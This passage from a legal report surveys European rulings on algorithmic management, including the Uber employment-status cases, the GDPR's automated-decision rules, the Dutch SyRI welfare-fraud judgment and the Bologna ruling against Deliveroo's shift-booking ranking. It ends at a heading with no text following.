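# Court rulings on algorithmic management and what they established about accountability

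## Management by software and the laws courts have applied to it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price, monitor, rate or end people's work, in place of or alongside human managers. Ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms were the first to use it widely, and many conventional employers have since adopted it. Since 2020 courts and regulators, most of them European, have had to decide what a company owes a worker whom its software has scored, paid or cut off. The worker may want an explanation, a review by a person, a copy of the data, or the job back, and the law treats each demand differently.

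The Amsterdam District Court's (2021) findings about Uber, the American ride-hailing company, show what such software does over a driver's day. The driver opens the app and has to accept Uber's current terms, which the company changes fairly often and does not negotiate. A selfie confirms that the account holder is the one driving. An algorithm then compares all the ride requests made in an area at about the same time with the drivers' positions and directions of travel, and determines who will receive which offer. The offer shows the pick-up point, the expected driving time and the passenger's rating. Uber told the court that it limits this information so that drivers cannot accept only the best-paying rides. Uber also sets the fare and keeps 25% of it.

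Uber's app logs out a driver who ignores three offers in a row, though the driver can log in again, and Uber may block a driver who cancels more than 20% of accepted rides. After each ride the passenger gives a score from 1 to 5, and a driver whose average is below 4.5 can lose access to the app. Drivers with an average of at least 4.85, enough points and very few cancellations earn a rank. The highest rank, which about 2% of drivers held, puts a driver at the front of the digital queue at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport.

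Suspected fraud is another ground for exclusion. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes how four drivers went to court after Uber's systems flagged them for fraud and the company deactivated their accounts. Deactivation blocks a worker's account, temporarily or permanently, so the worker can't earn through the platform. FNV, the Dutch trade union that brought the Amsterdam case, argued that many drivers spend 80 to 90% of their driving time on Uber. For these drivers, a blocked account is close to dismissal.

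Estimates of how many people work under such software vary by survey. De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament's research service, put the share of EU workers affected at 42.3%, ranging from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark, and estimated that it could reach 55.5% in the medium term. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by the EU agency for research on working conditions, draws on the same 2024 survey but gives lower figures. A computer program monitors the performance of 19% of employees, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the working hours of 10%. Eurofound leaves out the self-employed, which may explain part of the difference. A survey of firms instead of workers found that only 14.5% of firms used such systems. De Micheli and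 colleagues advise caution with all of these numbers.

In an OECD survey, 28% of managers worried that accountability for a wrong decision was unclear, and 27% had trouble following the logic of the tools they used. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution asking for new legislation, cites these findings.

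### Is the app an employer?

Much of the early litigation over platforms was about employment status, and judges had to decide whether control by software counts as an employer's control. In *Uber v Aslam*, in February 2021, the UK Supreme Court held that Uber's drivers were "workers", a category in British law between employee and self-employed that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. The judges cited Uber's control over fares and terms, its monitoring of how often drivers declined rides, and its use of ratings to decide who could stay on the platform. That September, the Amsterdam District Court went further and found that the drivers had full employment contracts. Dutch law requires work, pay and authority for such a contract, and the court reasoned that employers now often exercise authority indirectly, through digital means. Uber had said at the hearing that it could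 adjust the app's settings, which would change the drivers' ranks and the rides they received. The court found that drivers had little of the entrepreneurial freedom Uber claimed for them. They could choose their hours, refuse rides and use rival apps, but once they logged in, Uber used an algorithm to reward, instruct and discipline them. The court called this "modern employer authority" and applied the taxi industry's collective agreement.

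The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the 2021 Dutch ruling on 27 January 2026. In February 2025, the Dutch Supreme Court had given weight in the same dispute to how far a driver is a genuine entrepreneur, so two drivers who do identical work may be classified differently, according to a summary by GGI, a network of law and accountancy firms. The Court of Appeal found that six drivers who had joined Uber's appeal were self-employed, citing their investment in their cars, their choice of hours and their freedom to turn down rides, according to Insurance Journal's *Dutch Court Rules Uber Drivers Can Be Treated as Self-Employed* (2026). It could not establish on the available information that drivers in general had employment contracts, as the law firm act legal's *Uber drivers are not automatically employees* explains. The courts' attention had moved from what the app does, which is much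 the same for every driver, to each driver's own circumstances, so the test gives little help to a worker whose complaint is about the software.

### Why drivers turned to data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, protects anyone whose personal data an organisation handles, whether an employee, a freelancer or a customer. EU labour law, by contrast, generally covers "workers", a term that each member state defines for itself, as De Micheli and colleagues note. A driver can therefore bring a GDPR claim without first winning an argument about employment status that may take five years.

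The GDPR also lets workers demand the records they would need to prove a case. Turki points out that platforms and employers usually hold these records. But De Micheli and colleagues criticise the regulation's lack of a collective dimension, because its rights belong to individuals while a change to an algorithm affects a whole workforce at once.

### Article 22: decisions without people

The provision at the centre of most of these cases is Article 22, which has four paragraphs.

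Under the first, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for them. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as reliability or likely fraud. The article is usually read as a prohibition that applies even if the worker has not objected. EDRi (2026), an association of European digital rights groups, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions, and the EU Court of Justice also treats it as one.

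This paragraph applies only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision is solely automated when it is made without meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person with the authority, competence and information to change the outcome. An employee who approves whatever the software recommends does not meet that standard. Permanently losing an account clearly meets the significance threshold. It is harder to say whether a slightly worse ride offer does, even if a thousand such offers add up to a large loss of income.

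The second paragraph lists three exceptions. A company may use a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Platforms can most easily invoke the contract exception, since they have contracts with all their drivers. But the necessity test is strict, and Turki notes that under the present text, the fact that a human could have made the decision equally well can count against the company. Consent is a weak basis at work. The European Parliament considers it highly unlikely that people consent freely where there is a clear imbalance of power, as there is when a driver must click "accept" to earn anything that day.

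Under the third paragraph, a company that invokes the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. The fourth paragraph allows decisions under the exceptions to use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or trade union membership, only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law serving a substantial public interest, and in both cases with safeguards.

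If a driver's rating falls to 4.4 and the software closes the account by itself, Article 22 applies. The company then needs an exception, and if it relies on the contract, it must give the driver a way to reach a person and challenge the result. But if a member of staff who could keep the account open reads the file and decides to close it, Article 22 does not apply, and neither does its right to contest, although the driver has lost just as much. This gives companies a strong reason to say that a human was involved. It also limits the article's reach, because most current systems assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions, according to De Micheli and colleagues.

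### Articles 13 to 15: information and access

Three other articles give workers a right to information. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to provide it without waiting for a request. Article 13 covers data collected directly from the worker, such as the location signal of a driver's phone, while Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as a passenger's rating. Article 15, the right of access, lets workers request information themselves, including after something has gone wrong. The company normally has one month to answer.

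All three articles contain the same clause on automated decisions. The company must disclose that it makes decisions covered by Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", give meaningful information about the logic involved and about the decisions' significance and expected consequences for the person. In Article 15 this clause is point (h) of the first paragraph, and it is the source of what lawyers call the right to an explanation, though the articles do not use that phrase. An explanation of a decision already reached is mentioned only in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding.

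A driver who asks why their account was closed may therefore first have to show that the closure was solely automated, even though the company holds the evidence. Personal data is easier to obtain. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and to know its source, its recipients and the purposes for which it is used, whether or not an automated decision was made. Providing the copy must not harm the rights of others, and companies invoke this limit to protect passengers' privacy and their own trade secrets.

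Few workers are told much about the software before a dispute. In survey figures the Parliament cites, 18% of workers in the EU said their employer had explained its digital technologies to them in detail, including the drawbacks and workers' rights.

This wording was still in force in late 2026, but it may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states' governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. The Parliament was still discussing the package a month later.

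### Private life and discrimination

Some claims rest on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, an older law that protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with these rights only if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society for a listed aim, such as public safety or the country's economic well-being. In practice, judges ask whether the rules are clear enough for people to foresee how they will operate, and whether the intrusion is proportionate to the gain. The convention binds states, so it applies more directly to software run by governments than to software run by companies, but it can still reach private workplaces indirectly. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania's courts had failed to protect an engineer whose employer had monitored his messages.

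Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. For example, a scheduling program that gives the best hours to workers who never decline a Saturday shift would disadvantage those who keep the Sabbath, even if it holds no data on religion. The employer would have to show that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. EU Directive 2000/78 sets out this test for religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and other directives cover sex and ethnic origin. The employer's intent is irrelevant. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the employer, which helps considerably when the claimant cannot inspect the system.

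### Who decides, and whom the decision binds

A trial court, such as the Amsterdam District Court, hears the evidence and settles the dispute between the parties. Other judges may find its reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it. An appeal court can re-examine the case and replace the judgment, as happened with the Dutch ruling on employment status. Supreme courts generally consider only questions of law. Their rulings bind lower courts in Britain, while lower courts in the Netherlands and Italy usually follow them without being strictly required to.

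A data protection authority is a national regulator that enforces the GDPR. It can investigate a company, order changes and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its decisions bind the company, which can challenge them in court. If a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead. For Uber, that is the Dutch authority. Regulators do not award damages, so workers who want compensation have to sue or settle.

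The EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the widest reach. A national court that is unsure what a provision of EU law means can refer the question there. The national court still decides the case itself after receiving the answer, but courts and regulators in every member state must follow the same interpretation. An answer given in a dispute about consumer credit can therefore govern a driver's claim against a taxi platform.

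Few decisions on algorithmic management exist so far. *Case Law on Algorithmic Management at the Workplace* (Hießl, 2021, revised 2025) covers 22 judgments and nine administrative decisions from across Europe as of April 2025. These concern alleged as well as established violations of labour and privacy law. Because there are so few decisions, a single appeal can change much of the law that applies to the tens of millions of Europeans who work under these systems.

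## The Dutch ruling against SyRI, a welfare-fraud risk system (February 2020)

The Dutch government used SyRI to score residents and look for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. SyRI did not score workers, but the judgment against it is relevant here as an early ruling on what people must be able to know about a scoring system before anyone may use it on them. The Hague District Court (2020) held on 5 February that the legislation behind SyRI had no binding effect, chiefly because nobody outside the government could check how the system selected people. FNV, the union that later took Uber to court in Amsterdam, had joined the case on the side of several civil rights groups.

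### How SyRI produced a risk report

SyRI stands for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication". Its technique, linking records to detect possible fraud, was in use before a statute authorised it. In 2005 a project called Waterproof compared water companies' consumption figures with the registered living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. When the data protection authority criticised the project, the social security investigation service moved its record-linking into a closed environment known as the "black box". An amended act authorised the practice from January 2014. Parliament passed it without meaningful debate, according to a comment on OpenGlobalRights by the head of a New York University project on digital welfare states, and several legislators later had trouble remembering their part in it.

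To start a SyRI project, two or more public bodies applied to the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment. Municipalities, the employee insurance agency, the Social Insurance Bank, the tax authority, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could take part. The law allowed them to link 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. The court found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible".

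A foundation that handles data for municipalities collected the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes, and ran the coded files against a risk model. Each indicator carried points, with more points for circumstances that rarely occur, and anyone whose total reached a preset cut-off became a "potential hit". The foundation decoded the hits and sent them to the labour inspectorate, where analysts removed false positives and decided who was worth investigating. The Minister issued a risk report on each of these people to the bodies that had requested the project. The report could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. A report alone could not justify an enforcement decision, so officials still had to investigate.

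The state gave the court a few examples of what might raise a score. One was a person who drew welfare as a single householder but received a healthcare allowance for married couples. Another, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020), was low water use, which the article notes could also result from using rainwater, frugal habits or a broken meter. In an invented example, a resident gets 4 points for a low water bill and 3 for mismatched addresses. The total of 7 would make the resident a potential hit with a cut-off of 6, but not with one of 8. To contest the result, the resident would need to know the points, the cut-off and the evidence that either indicator is a sign of fraud.

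The state kept the risk model, the indicators and the data used in each project secret from the public and the judges, arguing that people could otherwise adjust their behaviour. The law did not require anyone to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or that a risk report about them existed. The government only had to announce each project in its official gazette. Residents could ask whether they were in the register, but they would first have to suspect that they were.

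Five SyRI projects began after 2014, in Rotterdam, Capelle aan den IJssel, Haarlem and elsewhere. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. AlgorithmWatch reports that the agencies carried out only two of the five projects, and that the newspaper *de Volkskrant* found that none had uncovered a new case of fraud. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, Rotterdam's mayor stopped one project in 2019 over doubts about its legal basis, after residents had protested.

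### Private life and the fight against fraud

The claimants relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the constitution but may apply human rights treaties directly (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, 2021). Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life but disagreed about how seriously, largely because they disagreed about what SyRI was. The claimants described a dragnet that used deep learning and data mining, while the state described a "simple decision tree" that compared existing records. The court said it could not assess the state's description because the state had chosen not to give it verifiable information. It accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not then use deep learning or data mining, but noted that the legislation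 would allow both.

The claimants also argued that a risk report was a solely automated decision, which Article 22 GDPR forbids, and that removing false positives did not amount to meaningful human involvement. The state denied this and added that it met the exceptions anyway. The court held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no investigation or penalty follows, because the report stays on file and other authorities can use it. It relied on European guidelines on when an effect is significant under Article 22. The court declined to decide whether SyRI made automated decisions in the GDPR's sense, or whether an exception applied, because it only needed to assess the size of the effect for its Article 8 analysis.

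The court also left open whether the legislation was clear and foreseeable enough to serve as a legal basis under Article 8. It followed *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), a case about stored fingerprints and DNA, in which the European Court of Human Rights did not decide the same question because the measure failed on other grounds.

The court sided with the state on SyRI's aim. It called social security a pillar of Dutch society and accepted that fraud erodes support for it. The state had put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest these figures. They argued that SyRI had produced no results and that stricter checks on applications would work better. The court replied that the European Court's case law did not require a government to prove in advance that an instrument works. It also agreed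 with the state that the authorities should use new technology against fraud.

### Why secrecy tipped the balance

The remaining question was whether the legislation was proportionate, meaning that it struck a "fair balance" between fighting fraud and intruding on private life. Drawing on *S. and Marper*, the court reasoned that a state applying new technology bears a special responsibility for getting this balance right. It then assessed the SyRI legislation against three GDPR principles: transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for specified purposes) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary).

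The court ruled against SyRI mainly because the system lacked transparency. The legislation did not specify which facts could justify concluding that someone posed an increased risk, what type of algorithm SyRI used, what method of analysis the inspectorate applied, or how it had validated the model and its indicators. The state assured the court that it used only validated models with indicators proven in practice, but the court could not check this. A person who was the subject of a risk report could therefore hardly defend themselves against it. The court added that residents whom SyRI had processed and cleared also could not know whether the authorities had handled their data on correct grounds.

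In paragraph 6.91 the court explained that "transparency, in the interest of verifiability" weighed so heavily because risk models can discriminate without anyone intending it. The claimants, supported by FNV and Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, had argued that if investigators search only districts with a bad reputation, they will find more irregularities there than elsewhere, and the findings will confirm the reputation. Alston called SyRI "the digital equivalent of fraud inspectors knocking on every door" in a neighbourhood.

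Given the amount of data and the use of risk profiles, the court saw a real risk that SyRI would make connections based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or an immigration background. It did not find that SyRI discriminated, and it said that using the system only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate. But the state had not disclosed the indicators or the model, so no one could tell whether it had done enough to prevent bias, and the court held this against the state.

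Analysts at the inspectorate checked the system's results for false positives, but the court held that this check was insufficient because the way they made the final selection was also secret. Their review therefore did not make the system's results verifiable.

The court objected to the lack of insight into the model, "or at least" to the lack of further legal safeguards to compensate for it. It did not insist that the government publish everything, and it did not list safeguards that would have been enough, though its other criticisms give some indication. Each participating body judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no independent party assessed the combined files before a project began. The steering group that advised the Minister had no binding powers and consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The state had carried out one data protection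 impact assessment for the legislation, before the GDPR applied, and none for the individual projects.

### What the court ordered

The court declared that the provisions on SyRI did not bind the four admissible claimants or the people whose interests they represent. It left in force a neighbouring provision that lets the same public bodies exchange data to fight fraud, and it said that using risk profiles for supervision does not in itself violate Article 8. Earlier Dutch rulings had allowed authorities to link files to select cases for inspection, but those rulings concerned limited datasets and profiles justified by objective criteria.

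The claimants had also asked for the risk models from two projects, but the court refused, so they stopped SyRI without learning how it worked. The court said that a separate administrative procedure existed for such requests and that the state did not have to hand over the models just because the legislation was unlawful. The court also refused to order the destruction of all the data collected. Because it had found a breach of Article 8, it did not examine whether SyRI also violated specific articles of the GDPR or the convention rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

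### Objections to the judgment

The ruling's reach is formally narrow. It comes from a trial court, concerns a statute, and protects only the claimants and those they represent, although Privacy First represents the interests of all Dutch citizens. For workers, the more important limit is that the ruling concerns state action. A driver cannot simply use the European Convention on Human Rights against Uber in the same way, and companies usually defend secrecy as protecting trade secrets rather than preventing fraudsters from evading detection. However, the transparency principle the court applied comes from the GDPR, which also binds companies.

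The court's use of the GDPR is contentious. Appelman and colleagues object that the court did not adequately explain why the GDPR's principles should determine the meaning of Article 8, which belongs to the convention of the Council of Europe, a separate legal order from the EU. The court could have applied the GDPR directly alongside Article 8. They suspect that it preferred the flexibility of the convention, which spared it a technical analysis and perhaps a referral to the EU Court of Justice. The court justified its approach by saying that both parties had argued on the basis that Article 8 includes these principles. That is a reasonable way to decide the dispute, but it means the judgment offers little guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR or the right to an explanation, which workers would soon invoke.

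Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020), three Dutch lawyers, warn that anyone hoping for a checklist of safeguards may be disappointed, since exact requirements are hard to extract from the long judgment. Dutch civil procedure may have allowed the state to show the model to the judges alone, but they doubt this would have saved SyRI, because data this sensitive may require the legislation itself to guarantee transparency. The highest Dutch courts had already warned in 2017 and 2018 that a citizen who cannot check an automated government decision is at a disadvantage when challenging it, so verifiability was less new than the publicity suggested.

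Critics of the state's welfare methods thought the court had been too deferential. A commentator on OpenGlobalRights found it "somewhat disappointing" that the judges accepted fraud detection as a pressing social need, and noted that comparable systems aimed at tax fraud by people on middle and higher incomes had met fierce opposition and soon disappeared. AlgorithmWatch compares an estimated €150 million a year in welfare fraud with €22 billion lost to tax fraud. Bastiaans and colleagues argue that the intrusion justified closer scrutiny, and that the court contradicted itself by promising a full review in one paragraph and restraint in another. The state lost anyway, but the court's deference affects what a government may try next. According to a University of Antwerp summary, the judgment implicitly legitimises predictive models, provided that citizens can verify them.

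The most serious criticism of the ruling concerns discrimination. Appelman and colleagues argue that by treating discrimination as a problem of transparency and safeguards, the court made it look like something a technical fix could solve. Publishing the indicators would show whom the model singles out, but someone would still have to decide whether it is right to place poor neighbourhoods under suspicion. The court could hardly have ruled on the effects of a model it had never seen, but it could have said more about the choice of neighbourhoods, which the state openly admitted.

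### After the judgment

The government did not appeal. State Secretary Tamara van Ark explained why to parliament on 23 April 2020, in the Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020). She wrote that SyRI had not proved effective or useful to the bodies meant to use it, that no projects were running, and that the ministry would not consider new applications. She also stressed that the court had accepted data analysis and algorithms as legitimate tools. Risk-based supervision and the joint intervention teams would continue, and the ministry planned to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards.

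The ruling offered uncertain help to people who had already lost benefits after a SyRI report. Bastiaans and colleagues explain that a change in case law does not normally count as a new fact that reopens a final decision. The authority could also argue that it had based the decision on evidence from its own investigation, not on the score. But there would have been no investigation without the score, and Bastiaans and colleagues thought a request for review was worth trying.

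Observers reported early effects mostly in public administration. The Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the employee insurance agency began reviewing its fraud systems in response to the ruling, and that municipal councils questioned local systems resembling SyRI. The tax authority also shut down a fraud detection system, but the data protection authority had been investigating it, so the judgment was not the only pressure. Amsterdam's city government said it had studied the ruling when designing a model to predict illegal use of housing, and that it was checking its algorithms for hidden bias. Appelman and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it remained to be seen whether other courts would also read the GDPR's principles into Article 8.

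Within months of the ruling, the government sent parliament a broader bill on data sharing between public bodies and their partners, which opponents called "Super SyRI". Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), a letter about the bill that the claimants' coalition sent to the cabinet in May, argued that the government had accepted the judgment by not appealing. By 2021 the bill had reached the Senate after two rounds of amendments. It covered financial fraud, money laundering, organised crime and complex health and safety cases. It did not initially cover welfare fraud, but it allowed the government to add further areas, including welfare, by decree. Appelman and colleagues considered this hard to reconcile with the state's special responsibility for new technology, because parliament would approve the framework without debating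 each system the government later built under it.

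## The Bologna ruling on Deliveroo's shift-booking ranking (December 2020)

Deliveroo, a British food-delivery platform, scored its riders in Italy and used the resulting ranking to decide how early each of them could book shifts. Three Bologna unions belonging to CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued in December 2019. On 31 December 2020, Judge Chiara Zompì of a Bologna court held that the system indirectly discriminated against riders who went on strike, because riders lost points for missing a shift whatever the reason. Barbera (2021), in *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione*, calls this the first Italian ruling on discrimination by algorithm and probably the first in Europe. The unions relied on anti-discrimination law instead of the GDPR, and they won although Deliveroo never revealed how it calculated the scores.

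### How a score set a rider's booking time

The judge worked out how the system operated from Deliveroo's contract and website and from witnesses on both sides (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021). Riders could receive delivery offers by booking a shift in advance or by logging in on the spot if a zone still had room. Every Monday Deliveroo opened the booking calendar for the following week, but it let riders in at three different times.

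| Calendar opened | Riders admitted | Weekly hours a rider could expect to book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Best-scoring 15% | Up to 40 |
| 15:00 | Next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everyone else | 1 or 2, sometimes none |

The hours are estimates by one rider, Antonio Prisco, who had been in all three groups and testified for the unions. Deliveroo's own witness, Martino Madelli, agreed that riders who could start booking at 11:00 had more shifts to choose from.

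Deliveroo calculated the score over 14 days from two measures, reliability and participation. Reliability fell when a rider booked a shift and did not log in within its first 15 minutes. A rider who logged in later could still make deliveries, but Deliveroo counted the shift as missed. Riders had to be inside the delivery zone to log in, and the app checked their location. Participation counted how often a rider was available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when most people order food.

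Riders could cancel a shift without penalty at least 24 hours ahead, but the parties disagreed about later cancellations. The unions said that these lowered a rider's score, while Deliveroo said that riders could cancel freely until the shift began. But Deliveroo warned riders on its website that a late cancellation brought that day into the 14-day calculation and could lower their statistics. Prisco testified that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the 15:00 group to the 17:00 group. Madelli first said that cancelling late made no difference to reliability, then conceded that it might occasionally affect participation. The judge concluded that a late cancellation could lower a rider's score, at least through its effect on participation.

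Deliveroo never disclosed how it weighted the two measures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the score is the average of two percentages, and a rider has booked 20 shifts in the 14 days, six of them in the weekend peak. If the rider works all 20, the score is 100. If the rider joins a strike on Saturday and misses two shifts, one of them in the peak, reliability drops to 18 out of 20, or 90%, and participation to five out of six, or about 83%, which gives a score of about 87. A rider who missed the same two shifts by oversleeping would get the same score. If the top 15% of riders all have at least 90 that week, the striker has to wait until 15:00 on Monday to book. By Prisco's estimates, the rider could then lose more than 20 hours of work in a later week because of one day's strike.

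The effect may have been slow to wear off. Deliveroo's website referred to 14 days worked, not 14 calendar days. If the program counted that way, the strike would have stayed in the calculation longer for riders with fewer shifts.

Commentators usually call the ranking algorithm "Frank", though the judge's reasoning does not depend on the name. Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a different program, which assigned deliveries and was unrelated to the scores.

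### Why unions could sue without naming a victim

Deliveroo's riders had self-employed contracts, and the judge did not need to decide whether they were really self-employed. Italian law expressly gives self-employed delivery riders the same protection against discrimination as employees, including in access to the platform. The legislative decree that implements EU Directive 2000/78 also covers access to self-employed work. Purificato (2021) notes in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* that the decree reaches further than the law on riders because it protects self-employed people in any occupation.

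The decree also lets a union bring a claim of collective discrimination in its own name if the people harmed are not directly and immediately identifiable and the union represents the interest at stake. The judge found that the unions met both conditions. The ranking affected every rider who joined a strike or was thinking of joining one, a group that nobody could list by name, and the unions' statutes committed them to fighting discrimination at work. Deliveroo objected that the unions had not shown that any riders were members. The judge replied that they did not have to show this or describe an individual case.

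For discrimination, at least, this supplies some of the collective dimension that critics say the GDPR lacks. It also meant that no rider had to sue the company that handed out the shifts. Borzaga and Mazzetti (2022), in *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e tutela dei lavoratori*, regard the unions' choice of law as strategic. Italian unions have a special remedy against anti-union conduct under the Workers' Statute of 1970, but courts have traditionally confined it to cases about employees. Purificato reports that in February 2021 a court in Florence refused to let unions use it against Deliveroo because of how the riders were classified. Anti-discrimination law avoided this problem and made the case easier to prove.

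### Whether a strike expresses a belief

Directive 2000/78 forbids discrimination based on belief but does not mention trade unions. To apply it to strikers, the judge followed a January 2020 ruling in which the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest civil court, held that "belief" is broader than religion and includes trade union convictions. That ruling protected workers who take part in union activities as well as those who are merely members. *Discriminazione per ragioni di affiliazione sindacale* (Battistelli, 2021) reports that a court in Palermo also read the word this way in another riders' case.

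Two Italian scholars, Puccetti and Tosi, denied that "belief" covers striking. Their objection has some force, because a rider may strike for a better rate per delivery without holding any ideology. Purificato replies that striking is one of the main ways unions defend their members, so the law should also protect people who act on their union convictions. She cites rulings in which the European Court of Human Rights interpreted freedom of association in light of freedom of thought. But those rulings concerned people who did not want to join a union, so they support her point only by analogy.

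When Purificato wrote, the EU Court of Justice had not ruled on the question. It has since said, in *L.F. v SCRL* (2022), that the directive does not cover trade union belief, though member states can protect it under their own laws. The Bologna reading therefore depends on Italian law, and unions elsewhere in the EU cannot assume it would work for them.

### What Deliveroo had to prove

Once the unions had presented facts suggesting discrimination, Deliveroo had to prove there was none. The judge called this a partial reversal of the burden of proof.

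Many of the unions' facts came from Deliveroo itself. The company told riders on its website that a shift counted only if they logged in within 15 minutes. In its defence, it said that a rider could log in 14 minutes and 59 seconds late without a penalty, which implied a penalty after that. A rider who booked a shift and went on strike without cancelling it would therefore get a lower reliability score. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, said that riders had been reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future work as well as that day's pay.

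Deliveroo could have answered by showing how it calculated the scores, but it did not. The judge wrote that without this explanation she could not examine the late-cancellation dispute more closely. She held that Deliveroo had to prove its version, partly because Italian courts expect the party closest to the evidence to produce it. She also relied on Deliveroo's own website, which contradicted the company's version.

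Barbera traces this approach to the EU Court of Justice. Since *Danfoss* (1989), an equal pay case, courts have been able to treat an employer's opaque system as evidence of discrimination, though not conclusive evidence. In *Meister* (2012), which concerned a rejected job applicant, the Court added that a defendant's refusal to give information must not undermine the aims of equality law.

The Hague court had also held secrecy against the party that chose it, but did so while weighing privacy against the state's fight against fraud. The Bologna court treated secrecy as a failure to produce evidence, an argument that works equally well against a private company but does not force it to disclose anything. Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, sees the bans on discrimination as a powerful way to make employers open up their algorithms,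 but Deliveroo kept its formula secret and accepted the consequences. The judge also did not need to ask whether a person had reviewed the scores, which would become a central question in the drivers' cases against Uber.

### Why treating all absences alike was unlawful

Deliveroo argued that its system could not discriminate because the company did not know, or want to know, why a rider had missed a shift. Deliveroo called this "unconsciousness" and the unions called it "blindness". The judge found that this was what made the system discriminatory. It treated riders who were on strike the same as riders who stayed at home on a whim, although their situations were different, and this put strikers at a particular disadvantage. The unions did not have to prove that the company meant to punish strikes.

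Deliveroo said that riders could protect their scores by logging in and then refusing every order. The judge answered that they would first have to travel to the delivery zone, which amounts to turning up for work during a strike. Cancelling in advance would not help either, because Deliveroo could then replace the strikers and the strike would have no effect. Italian law also allows strikes without notice. Puccetti and Tosi argue that riders protest more effectively by all logging in and refusing to work. Purificato replies that riders invented this tactic because the platform keeps more riders than it needs and can easily replace those who stay away. In her view, the tactic's success does not show that riders were free to strike in the ordinary way.

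The judge extended her reasoning to riders who were ill, disabled or looking after a sick child, but this part of the order is less developed. Disability is a ground in the directive, but ordinary illness and childcare are not, and she did not explain which ground would protect those riders. Her conclusion on indirect discrimination refers specifically to riders who take part in strikes.

Madelli's testimony further weakened the claim that the system was blind to the reasons for absences. He said that Deliveroo did consider the reason in two cases, when an accident kept a rider from working consecutive shifts and when the platform had a technical failure. Staff then used a special program to simulate the rider's attendance or remove the missed shift from the record, so Deliveroo could correct a score when it wanted to. The judge wrote that the platform could take off its blindfold, and that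 it had deliberately chosen not to do so for strikes.

Deliveroo could still have won by justifying its rule. It argued that tracking missed shifts was legitimate because the riders were self-employed, and appropriate because the system ignored why they missed shifts. The judge found these claims abstract and unsupported by evidence. Barbera adds that neither claim justifies the rule. Whether riders are self-employed affects who can claim protection, not whether a rule is justified, and the second argument amounts to saying that a neutral rule cannot discriminate because it is neutral.

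The company's better argument was that the ranking improved efficiency by encouraging riders to cancel shifts they didn't want so others could take them. The judge accepted that Deliveroo could encourage this and did not object to booking priority itself. She objected that riders had no chance to justify an absence on legally protected grounds. A platform could apparently keep a similar ranking if it excused those absences, but it would have to learn who had been ill or on strike, and the GDPR treats data on health and union membership as sensitive. The order contains no guidance on how to collect such data.

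Deliveroo also stressed that booking was optional, since riders could log in without a reservation. The judge replied that a second way to get work did not make the first one lawful. Advance bookings could also fill most or all of the places in some areas, and Prisco said he had never managed to find a free one.

Barbera thinks the evidence could have supported a finding of direct discrimination, which would have left Deliveroo with no chance to justify itself. If the company could excuse absences and chose not to excuse strikes, she argues, it may have been treating strikers worse because they were strikers. Carinci also classifies the case as direct discrimination. But Deliveroo penalised nearly every other absence too, which fits the judge's classification better. Evidence about why Deliveroo introduced the ranking might have changed that assessment. The unions alleged that the company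 introduced it when riders began to strike in 2017 and 2018, but the judge did not base her decision on that claim.

### What the court ordered

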